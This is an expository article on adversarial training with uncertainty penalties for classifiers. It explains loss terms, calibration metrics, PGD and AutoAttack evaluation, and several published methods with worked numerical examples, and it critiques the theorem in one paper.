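# Adversarial training with an uncertainty penalty

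## The loss function and the terms it uses

Adversarial training with an uncertainty penalty is a way to train classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs or sentences into classes. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and users read the largest one as the model's confidence. The method aims to produce a model that still answers correctly when someone has slightly altered the input to mislead it, and whose confidence remains a usable guide to whether an answer is right. Training adjusts the model to lower a single number, the loss. One part of the loss is lower when the model answers correctly, and another part, the uncertainty penalty, depends on how the model's uncertainty changes between the original input and the altered one.

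The need for the penalty goes back to a finding by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed every pixel of an image slightly, in whichever direction raised the model's loss. In one case, a change too small to see altered a network's label for a photograph. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the changes were larger (a quarter of the pixel range) but left the digits readable. A network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on altered digits cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%, high enough for them to look like correct answers.

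Newer and much larger models have the same problem. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that three strong attacks reduce the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On most of 16 datasets, the attacks also lower its uncertainty, so someone looking only at its confidence would mistake the attacked images for easy ones.

### The general loss

Most versions of the method fit one formula:

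L = task loss + λ × penalty(x, x′)

The clean input x is an original example. The perturbed input x′ is a changed version of x that should keep the same correct label. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed between them; for images it is often 8/255 per pixel, or 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. The task loss is lower when the model answers correctly, and researchers compute it on x, on x′ or on both. The weight λ, which some papers write as β, sets how much the penalty counts. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty. If λ is very large, a useless model that gives every input the same probabilities can do well, because its output is the same for x and x′.

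A consistency penalty grows as the outputs on x and x′ move apart. A calibration penalty grows as the model's confidence departs from its accuracy. Some models output a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities, and their penalties can depend on the amount of evidence behind the prediction.

As a numerical example of these terms, suppose a classifier sorts images into three animal classes and receives a photograph of a cat, first clean and then perturbed.

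| Input | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, x | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Perturbed, x′ | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.39 |

The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05 give the probabilities in the first row.

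Cross-entropy, the usual task loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 for the clean photograph and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 for the perturbed one. Predictive entropy, −Σ p ln p summed over the classes, measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of the correct label. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10, when the three classes are equally probable. The perturbation multiplies the cross-entropy by about eight and halves the entropy, which is the confident error that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

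KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: KL(p‖p′) = Σ p ln(p/p′). It is 1.62 from the clean row to the perturbed row and 1.19 in the other direction, so a penalty that uses it must be defined with a direction. If the penalty is the divergence from clean to perturbed, and the task loss is computed on the clean photograph, the total loss is about 2.0 at λ = 1 and about 8.4 at λ = 5, where the penalty makes up nearly all of it.

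The choice of which quantity to penalize matters as much as the penalty's weight. If the perturbation had only swapped the probabilities of cat and dog, to 0.20 and 0.70, the entropy would be unchanged. A penalty on the change in entropy would then be zero even though the answer would be wrong, whereas the KL divergence would be 0.63.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so nobody can read it off a single photograph. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define by sorting n predictions into bins of similar confidence:

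ECE = Σ (size of bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the animal classifier labels 100 clean photographs with confidence 0.7 and gets 70 right, then labels 100 perturbed ones with confidence 0.9 and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 in the first bin and 0.6 in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.30.

In theory, cross-entropy should already produce good calibration, because its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. But Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was far more confident than accurate on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, while a 5-layer network of an older design was well calibrated. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all of its training set correctly, it can lower cross-entropy further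 only by becoming more confident in those answers. That finding describes the networks of 2017. Some later designs, including vision transformers, combine high accuracy with good calibration, according to the review of calibration measures in *VOLTA* (2026). Good calibration on ordinary images does not guarantee good calibration on perturbed ones, which the theoretical argument covers only if training includes them.

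ECE can also be zero when a model's confidence gives no information about which answers to trust. For example, on a test set with equal numbers of cats, dogs and foxes, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence one third is right one third of the time, so its ECE is zero.

### Searching for the perturbed input

Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs that a search has picked out because the model does badly on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems. An inner search looks for the change within the budget that makes the loss largest, and an outer step adjusts the model's weights to make that worst-case loss smaller. Their inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an image runs as follows:

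1. Start from x plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel one small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back to the limit any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and take the result as x′.

The outer step then updates the weights on x′ as in ordinary training, and the search starts over the next time the example comes up. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, implies that an update computed at the worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

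Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 7 search steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images perturbed by a 20-step search. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Networks trained at this budget on a one-step search, which takes less computation, overfitted to that search and had no resistance to PGD.

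Training with an uncertainty penalty also requires choosing what the search should maximise. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Variational Bayesian Inference and Maximum Uncertainty Regularization* (Do, Tran and Venkatesh, 2021) compares three options. Standard adversarial training looks for the x′ with the highest loss on the correct label. Virtual adversarial training looks for the x′ whose output differs most from the output on x, and this x′ can have very low entropy if its predicted class is different. The paper's method looks for the x′ with the highest entropy. For the cat photograph, one search may return a confident "dog" and another an image on which the three classes are nearly level, and the model learns little about one from a penalty computed on the other. Do and colleagues measured classification error with few labels, but not confidence under attack.

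### AutoAttack

PGD is also used to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs them within a stated budget. If the attack is too weak to find a harmful x′ within that budget, a fragile model can appear robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many such failures to PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. In the animal example, multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the label unchanged but raises the probability of "cat" above 0.99999. The gradient of the cross-entropy, which step 2 of PGD relies on, then nearly vanishes, and the search stalls. When they divided one published model's logits by a constant, PGD worked again and the model's apparent robustness shrank. Uncertainty penalties also change how confident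 a model is, so they may change how well PGD works against the model without changing how easily its answers flip.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. It has since become a popular benchmark, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

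In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models using AutoAttack scores. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images. Its accuracy on attacked images compares with 45.8% in 2017, which was measured with an easier test than AutoAttack. Robust models on the benchmark were still less accurate on clean images, trailing ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture by 7.6 points on average. These figures measure only whether the predicted labels are correct, not whether an attacked model's confidence is meaningful.

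### Selective prediction and AUGRC

Confidence can be used for selective prediction, in which the system answers when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise declines, perhaps passing the case to a person. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the animal classifier would decline to answer for the clean cat, which it classified correctly with confidence 0.70, but would answer "dog" for the perturbed cat, with confidence 0.90.

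A method can look better at one threshold than it does overall, so researchers average over all thresholds. The most common average has been the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is still used, for example in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few very confident errors can dominate AURC. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its answers got the better AURC because of images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

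They proposed the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each threshold it counts the inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong, as a share of all inputs and not just of the accepted ones, and then averages that share over all levels of coverage. The score runs from 0 to ½, and lower is better. For plain right-or-wrong errors it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

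where acc is accuracy and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The switch had consequences: the three best of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six datasets.

By the same formula, AUGRC at 80% accuracy is 0.02 if confidence ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, and 0.10 if confidence is random. If an attack cuts accuracy to 50%, even a perfect ranking gives 0.125. A worse AUGRC on perturbed inputs may therefore reflect more errors, less informative confidence, or both. Distinguishing these cases requires the accuracy on the same inputs.

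### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Out-of-distribution data differ from the training data, but the literature uses the phrase for at least four kinds of difference. The narrowest is an unseen attack, in which someone searches for a harmful x′ with a method or under a limit not used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026), for instance, takes models from a leaderboard for attacks with per-pixel limits and also attacks them under limits on the total size of the change. Another kind is corruption, in which noise, blur or bad weather degrades the image without an adversary.

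A new dataset may contain different images of the same classes, or it may contain classes that were absent from training, in which case every answer is wrong and high uncertainty is the only good outcome. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports calibration on corrupted images (ImageNet-C) separately from calibration on new images such as those in ImageNetV2. A new task changes what the model is used for, as when a language model trained to classify the sentiment of reviews is used to classify whether one sentence follows from another. An improvement on one of these is weak evidence of improvement on the others, because an unseen attack within the old budget stays very close to the training images, while a new task may share almost nothing with them.

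### Origins

The loss comes partly from semi-supervised learning, where only some training examples have labels. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) introduced the Π-model, which passes each image through the network twice with different random noise. Its loss is cross-entropy on the labelled images plus a weighted mean squared difference between the two outputs on all images. For the two rows of the cat example, that difference is 0.305. The weight starts at zero and rises over the first 80 passes through the data. When it rose too fast, the network easily got stuck and failed to learn a meaningful classification. On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels, but only from 6.05% to 5.56% with all 50,000. Unlike adversarial training, the Π-model used random perturbations, and the paper judged it by error rate, not uncertainty.

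The link to uncertainty came from work on deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) added adversarial training to smooth the predicted probabilities around each training example, using a one-step search and a budget of 1% of the input range. On MNIST, it improved accuracy and the quality of the probabilities at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was "not strictly necessary in all cases". Their loss added the cross-entropy on x′ to the cross-entropy on x, with no term comparing the two outputs. Virtual adversarial training already had such a term, and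 TRADES later made one central to adversarial training.

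## Deciding how uncertainty should respond to a perturbation

The first decision is what the model's uncertainty should do when its input changes. Researchers have published losses with at least four different goals: uncertainty should stay the same, rise with the size of the change, match the actual error rate, or rise only where the model's predictions are unstable.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a film review, and someone then misspells "wonderful" as "wonderfull". The review's meaning hasn't changed, so the confidence should stay near 0.95. Now suppose someone blurs and stretches the cat photograph, which the animal classifier labelled correctly with confidence 0.70, until nobody could tell which animal it shows. The image no longer favours any of the three classes, so the confidence should fall to about 0.33. The table gives the confidence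 each goal would produce.

| What uncertainty should do | Review with one typo | Unrecognisable photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 0.95 | 0.70, which is far too high |
| Rise with the size of the change | Slightly below 0.95 | About 0.33 |
| Match the error rate | 0.95, if the model gets 95% of such reviews right | 0.33, if the model can only guess |
| Rise where predictions are unstable | 0.95, if other typos leave the output unchanged | Low only if the output varies between distorted versions |

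Keeping uncertainty constant makes sense when the perturbation is a typo, and a consistency penalty trains for this directly. But the original output has to be reliable. If the classifier assigned a 95% probability to an enthusiastic review being negative, the penalty would train it to repeat that error on misspelled versions of the review.

Uncertainty that rises with the size of the change suits blur, noise and other changes that gradually destroy information, provided the system may decline to answer. It suits text less well, because the number of altered characters is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. For example, replacing "not" with "now" can reverse a review. It also has a drawback for images, because a model that becomes unsure after a change of 8/255 per pixel will decline images that a person could still label easily.

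Matching uncertainty to the error rate gives a sensible answer in both examples, but someone has to choose which predictions to use when calculating that rate. The animal classifier was right on 70% of clean photographs and 30% of perturbed ones. If its outputs do not distinguish the two kinds, its calibrated confidence is 0.66 when a tenth of the photographs are perturbed and 0.50 when half are, so a model calibrated for one rate of attack is miscalibrated for another.

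Tying uncertainty to instability doesn't require assuming how common attacks are. It also doesn't require labels, because it compares the model's outputs on several versions of the same input. But it misses stable errors, such as a classifier predicting "dog" with confidence 0.90 for every distorted version of a cat image.

### Confidence that falls with distance

Ordinary adversarial training rewards high confidence in the correct label everywhere within the perturbation budget. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suspected that this is why the resulting robustness often doesn't extend beyond the budget. A model can remain unsure at any distance from an image, but it can't remain confident in one class in every direction because it will eventually reach images of other classes. They therefore trained models to be unsure about perturbed images,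 so that a system could decline to classify them.

Half of each training batch is clean and keeps its ordinary labels. The other half goes through three steps:

1. A PGD search looks within the budget for the x′ with the highest confidence in any wrong class. The usual search, for low confidence in the correct class, might return an image on which all the classes are level, and the system would decline that image anyway.
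2. The size of the change, d, is the largest change to any pixel. It determines how much of the correct label remains: s = (1 − d/ε)^ρ, with ρ set to 10.
3. The model trains with cross-entropy towards a target that gives the correct class s + (1 − s)/K and every other class (1 − s)/K, where K is the number of classes.

For the three-class animal classifier, the targets for a perturbed cat are as follows.

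| Size of change, as a share of the budget | Target for "cat" | Target for "dog" and for "fox" | Entropy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The target is almost uniform once the perturbation reaches a fifth of its budget, so uncertainty rises steeply near the clean image and then levels off. This loss still fits the general formula because cross-entropy is linear in its target. The loss on x′ equals s times the ordinary cross-entropy plus (1 − s) times a penalty for departing from equal probabilities, and the weight on the penalty grows with the size of the perturbation.

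Low confidence can also resolve a conflict that ordinary adversarial training cannot. Stutz and colleagues analyse a toy problem with two points that have different labels and lie exactly ε apart. Adversarial training also assigns each point's label to the other point, so the best classifier misclassifies the rarer one. If that point makes up 30% of the data, the error rate is 30%. With a uniform target at distance ε, the perturbed copies favour neither label, so the clean examples determine the predictions and the error rate is zero.

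To decide when the model should decline to answer at test time, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold using only clean images, so that the model declined at most 1% of those it classified correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6. They then ran up to seven kinds of attack, with as many as 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and kept the most confident result for each image. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers among attacked images that passed the threshold. During training, both methods perturbed only half of each batch, by at most 0.03 per pixel (about 8/255).

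| Attack used in the test | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per pixel, as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| 0.06 per pixel | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on Euclidean size | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Limit on the sum of all changes | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
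| Limit on the number of changed pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

On SVHN, the new method did better against every attack. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than adversarial training at the budget used in training, and at twice that budget it mislabeled almost every image it accepted. It did better on CIFAR-10 against attacks that limit something other than the largest change to a pixel. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its error rate before any rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its error rate among accepted images was 8.5%, compared with 16.2% for adversarial training.

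In the original results on SVHN, even the most successful single attack run missed many of the new method's errors. It produced an error rate of 23.6%, while all 84 runs combined produced 39.1%. Against adversarial training, the best single run (52.1%) came close to the combined figure (56.0%). Confident errors were evidently hard to find in the new models, but not necessarily rare.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) retrained the models with the original recipe and attacked them with a search for confident errors that tries a range of step sizes. Its robustness measure counts the perturbed images that the model either classifies correctly or declines to classify. Against unseen attacks, the stronger search cut robustness from 62.3% to 9.1% on SVHN and from 38.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Against the kind of attack used in training, robustness fell from 64.1% to 45.3% and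 from 43.7% to 27.7%. Most of the resistance to unseen attacks survived only on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where robustness was 75.5% instead of 85.3%. Low confidence therefore seems to extend beyond the training budget for simple digits, but mostly not for photographs.

### Training for high entropy

Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, also trained models to be unsure about altered images, but they altered the images so much that the original label no longer applied. Their method, RCAD (Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions), takes a single step from x in the direction that raises the loss and then minimises

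L = cross-entropy on x − λ × predictive entropy on (x + α × gradient)

The step size α is about 0.5, roughly ten times as large as in adversarial training. The perturbed image no longer resembles a training image, so the model's prediction should have high entropy, as it should for the unrecognisable photograph but not for the typo.

RCAD is meant to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. A network can learn accidental patterns, such as a background texture that appears in many of its cat photographs. A large step along the gradient exaggerates these patterns, and training the network to be uncertain about the resulting image makes it rely on them less. Setlur and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with one informative feature and many noisy ones. Under certain conditions on the noise and the step size, the entropy term raises the weight on the informative feature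 and lowers the weights on the noisy ones.

Adding RCAD to four existing training methods on six image datasets improved test accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons. The gains were larger where data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than with label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with one that gives a little probability to every class. On the same 2,000 images, RCAD helped only when α exceeded 0.5. Label smoothing on the same distant images worked about as well as RCAD on a few benchmarks, which suggests that being unsure far from the data matters more than the exact formula. These results are for accuracy on clean images, so they are no reason to expect trustworthy confidence under attack.

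In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested whether high entropy protects a model against small perturbations. They subtracted the predictive entropy, weighted by λ = 2, from the cross-entropy loss, and trained models with and without adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
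|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Entropy term only | 94.71 | 21.12 | 5.01 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial training only | 86.47 | 67.51 | 43.03 | 10.26 |
| Adversarial training with entropy term | 87.87 | 69.63 | 45.95 | 19.56 |

Used alone, the entropy term gave partial resistance at 4/255 and very little at larger perturbations. A 10-step gradient search at 8/255 would have hidden this weakness, because it left the entropy-only model with 37.49% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 13.26% when Jin and colleagues used perturbed images made for a different network. An attacker who can use a model's own gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot, so these gradients were a poor guide to where the errors lay. Random search, with up to 10,000 changes per image, also found errors for about 6% of the images that had withstood the gradient attacks.

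Combined with adversarial training, the same term improved accuracy in every column and nearly doubled it at 16/255. The search may be part of the reason, because in the joint loss it maximises cross-entropy minus λ times entropy and so favours errors that are also confident. With λ = 2, the confident "dog" in the perturbed-cat example scores 3.00 − 2 × 0.39 = 2.22, whereas an image with three equally likely classes scores 1.10 − 2 × 1.10 = −1.10. When Jin and colleagues adapted the attack to models with smoothed outputs, the gain at 16/255 shrank from about 9 points to about 7.

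Their own explanation concerns how quickly the logits change around an image. They measured the margin, which is the gap between the correct logit and the next highest, and divided it by the fastest rate at which the logits change as the input moves. This ratio estimates how far an image can move before the predicted label changes. The entropy term raised the ratio from 0.19 to 2.81 without adversarial training and from 0.64 to 2.99 with it. Shrinking all the logits by a constant factor would not change the ratio, so the entropy term did more than rescale them.

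However, the estimate assumes that the logits change at a steady rate, and without adversarial training they did not. Under attack, the entropy-only model's logits deviated from a straight-line prediction by 52.5 times the predicted change, compared with 4.4 times in an ordinary model. In the adversarially trained models, the entropy term raised this figure only from 4.6 to 5.4, so the longer estimated distance did make the model more robust. Jin and colleagues judged their models by accuracy. Their term raises uncertainty on both clean and perturbed images, and their experiments do not show whether the remaining differences in confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

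### Confidence that matches the error rate

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, used attacks to find which clean images a model is overconfident about. They measured the smallest change to each test image that flipped the model's answer, then sorted the images into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest to flip. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between confidence and accuracy, measured by ECE, was largest for the images that were easiest to flip and close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet followed the same general trend, except that its most easily flipped images were fairly well calibrated.

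Their method, adaptive label smoothing, sorts the training images into ten groups in the same way and gives each group its own soft labels. After every pass through the data, it updates the target probability of the correct class for each group:

new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

The confidence and accuracy come from the matching group of a held-out validation set, and α is a small step size. If the most fragile group has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75, its target falls from 1 to 0.985 after one pass with α = 0.1, and keeps falling until the gap closes. If the model becomes underconfident, the target rises again. The model trains only on clean images, and the perturbations are used only to sort those images into groups.

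On CIFAR-10, this reduced ECE from 2.49% to 0.64%. Ordinary label smoothing reached 1.07%, and temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen after training, reached 0.80%. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 6.11% to 2.27%, but mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, did better at 1.69%.

In the same comparison, the confidence-calibrated training of Stutz and colleagues had an ECE of 2.37% on CIFAR-10, about the same as an ordinary network's, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, which is worse. Training the model to be unsure about attacked images did not make its confidence on clean images match its accuracy.

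Qin and colleagues also tested the new method on corrupted and unfamiliar images. With a smaller network, it reduced average ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 16.7% to 6.4%, about the same as an ensemble of five ordinary networks (6.5%). On corrupted ImageNet images, it reduced the average from 10.7% to 6.9%, but the ensemble reached 4.2%. They also showed CIFAR-100 images to models trained on CIFAR-10 and used the models' uncertainty to tell the two datasets apart. The AUROC, here the chance that a random CIFAR-100 image gets higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, was 0.885 for the new method and 0.832 for ordinary label smoothing.

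Part of the improvement can be had without knowing which images are fragile. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where an ordinary network had an ECE of 18.2%, temperature scaling reached 14.0% without using that information. Adaptive label smoothing reached 14.2% when it sorted the images once in advance, and 13.2% when it kept attacking the model during training, which takes much more computation. Adaptive label smoothing was meant to improve calibration on clean and naturally shifted data, not under deliberate attack.

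Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) studied deliberate perturbations in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. They found that an attacker could raise an ImageNet model's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing any predicted label. They then used randomised smoothing, in which a system classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. It guarantees that no change to the image up to a certain Euclidean size, called the radius, can alter the predicted label. It also gives lower and upper limits on the confidence within that radius.

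Emde and colleagues used these limits to calculate the worst calibration an attacker could cause. The calculation is simple for the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score is worst when each right answer is at its lower confidence limit and each wrong answer is at its upper limit. Suppose one right answer has confidence 0.70 with limits of 0.55 and 0.82, and one wrong answer has confidence 0.60 with limits of 0.45 and 0.75. The Brier score is (0.30² + 0.60²)/2 = 0.225 without an attack and at most (0.45² + 0.75²)/2 = 0.383 with one.

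ECE is harder because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into a different bin. Finding the worst case therefore requires choosing bins and confidences jointly, which Emde and colleagues did with an approximate numerical solver.

Their adversarial calibration training uses calibration to choose x′. An inner search looks for perturbations that maximize either the Brier score or the estimated worst-case ECE, and the outer step reduces ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed inputs. There is no separate penalty and no λ. They fine-tuned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models this way for ten epochs. The table gives the worst-case ECE, in per cent, at four radii.

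| Training | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 |
| Fine-tuned on the Brier score | 9.97 | 27.07 | 41.32 | 52.13 |
| Fine-tuned on worst-case ECE | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 |

The method made little difference at small radii. At the largest radius it reduced the possible gap between confidence and accuracy by 9.3 points, but a possible gap of 47 points is still far too large for anyone to rely on the confidence. The guaranteed accuracy at that radius was also only 35% to 38%.

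The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each starting model and reported the best. They did check that further ordinary adversarial training could not produce the same calibration. Results were similar on three other datasets of small images, but on ImageNet the improvement was only 1% to 2%.

### Uncertainty that rises where predictions are unstable

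Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare a model's uncertainty with its own instability. Sensitivity, S, is the average divergence between the output on x and the outputs on several perturbed versions of it. The paper's score is

score = S − λ × H

where H is the predictive entropy on x. A positive score means that the output changes more under perturbation than the model's uncertainty would warrant. By default, half of the perturbations are paraphrases, 30% are small edits such as synonyms and punctuation, and 20% come from a search for harmful changes. The training loss has three parts:

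L = task loss + α × consistency loss + β × max(0, score)

The task loss is cross-entropy on x, and the consistency loss is again the average divergence between the outputs. The last part is zero when uncertainty is at least as large as instability requires, so it does not penalize a model for being cautious.

The worked example makes a small change to the characters in the question "What is the capital of France?" An ordinary model had a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02, so its score at λ = 1 was 0.32. After training with the full loss, sensitivity was 0.11, entropy was 0.14, and the score was −0.03. Most of the improvement came from lower sensitivity and the rest from higher entropy. The higher entropy is arguably undesirable here, because the change leaves the answer as obvious as before. An ideal model would have reduced its sensitivity to zero and stayed certain.

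The consistency loss treats the output on the perturbed input as fixed, so training moves the clean output towards the perturbed one. For the photograph of the cat, that would pull a correct "cat" towards a confident "dog", while the task loss would pull the other way. The paper describes the opposite aim, making the perturbed output match the reference output, which would require holding the clean output fixed instead.

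#### The bound on risk

Hiremath and Hiremath present a theorem that is meant to show why a low score makes a model safer. Its main inequality, numbered (11) in the paper, is

worst-case risk ≤ risk on x + L_D × score + κ

The worst case is over all inputs within the perturbation budget. L_D converts a difference between outputs into a difference in risk. κ is positive only when the model predicts fewer errors than the best possible classifier would make.

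The inequality is false in general. The inputs within the budget include x, so the worst-case risk cannot be lower than the risk on x. But when the score is negative and κ is zero, the right-hand side is lower than the risk on x. The model trained on the full loss has a negative score in the paper's example.

The proof in the appendix has several errors. It replaces the largest divergence within the budget with the average divergence. The average is never larger, so this can lower the right-hand side, and the upper bound may no longer hold. If one paraphrase in a hundred changes the output and the other 99 don't, the largest divergence is a hundred times the average.

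The theorem's condition on λ is also reversed. The proof replaces −ψ(H) with −λH, where ψ(H) is the least risk that a given entropy H implies. This preserves the bound only if λH is no larger than ψ(H), but the theorem assumes that it is at least as large. Under that assumption, raising λ could make the supposed upper bound on risk arbitrarily low. Correcting the condition would not fix the proof, because an earlier step adds and subtracts ψ(H) and a later step drops the added term.

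For plain right-or-wrong errors, a simpler bound does hold. The worst-case risk is at most the risk on x plus the largest divergence, measured as total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). This bound supports combining a consistency penalty with a worst-case search, but because it contains no entropy, it doesn't support the entropy term, which is the new part of the method.

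Even this bound uses an unusual definition of risk, based on the model's own probabilities rather than the true label. The classifier labels the perturbed cat "dog" with probability 0.90, so the risk under this definition is only 0.10, even though the answer is wrong. The paper's guarantee for selective prediction with this score relies on inequality (11), so it fails too.

#### The experiments

Without the theorem, only the experiments support the method. In the question-answering test, Hiremath and Hiremath removed one part of the loss at a time.

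| Training loss | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | ECE | AUROC for predicting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.058 | 0.741 |
| Without the entropy term | 0.746 | 0.702 | 0.079 | 0.692 |
| Without the consistency term | 0.747 | 0.681 | 0.063 | 0.718 |
| Task loss only | 0.742 | 0.618 | 0.142 | 0.621 |

Robust accuracy here is measured on inputs drawn from the same mixture of perturbations as in training, which is an easier test than a full worst-case search. The consistency term alone raised robust accuracy by 0.084 and the entropy term alone by 0.063, but together they raised it by only 0.113. This overlap is unsurprising, because a model can lower the entropy term by becoming less sensitive to perturbations as well as by becoming less certain. The entropy term mattered more for ECE and predicting errors. Ordinary adversarial training reached a robust accuracy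 of 0.698 with an ECE of 0.157, and temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.071 without changing robust accuracy.

The reported AUROC of 0.741 is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies, which are 0.812, 0.852 and 0.891 when the model answers 90%, 80% and 70% of the questions. If both come from the same test questions, these accuracies imply an AUROC of about 0.79, even if the score ranks questions no better than chance within each of the bands these cutoffs create. An AUROC of 0.741 would require the score to do worse than chance somewhere among the questions it rates as safest.

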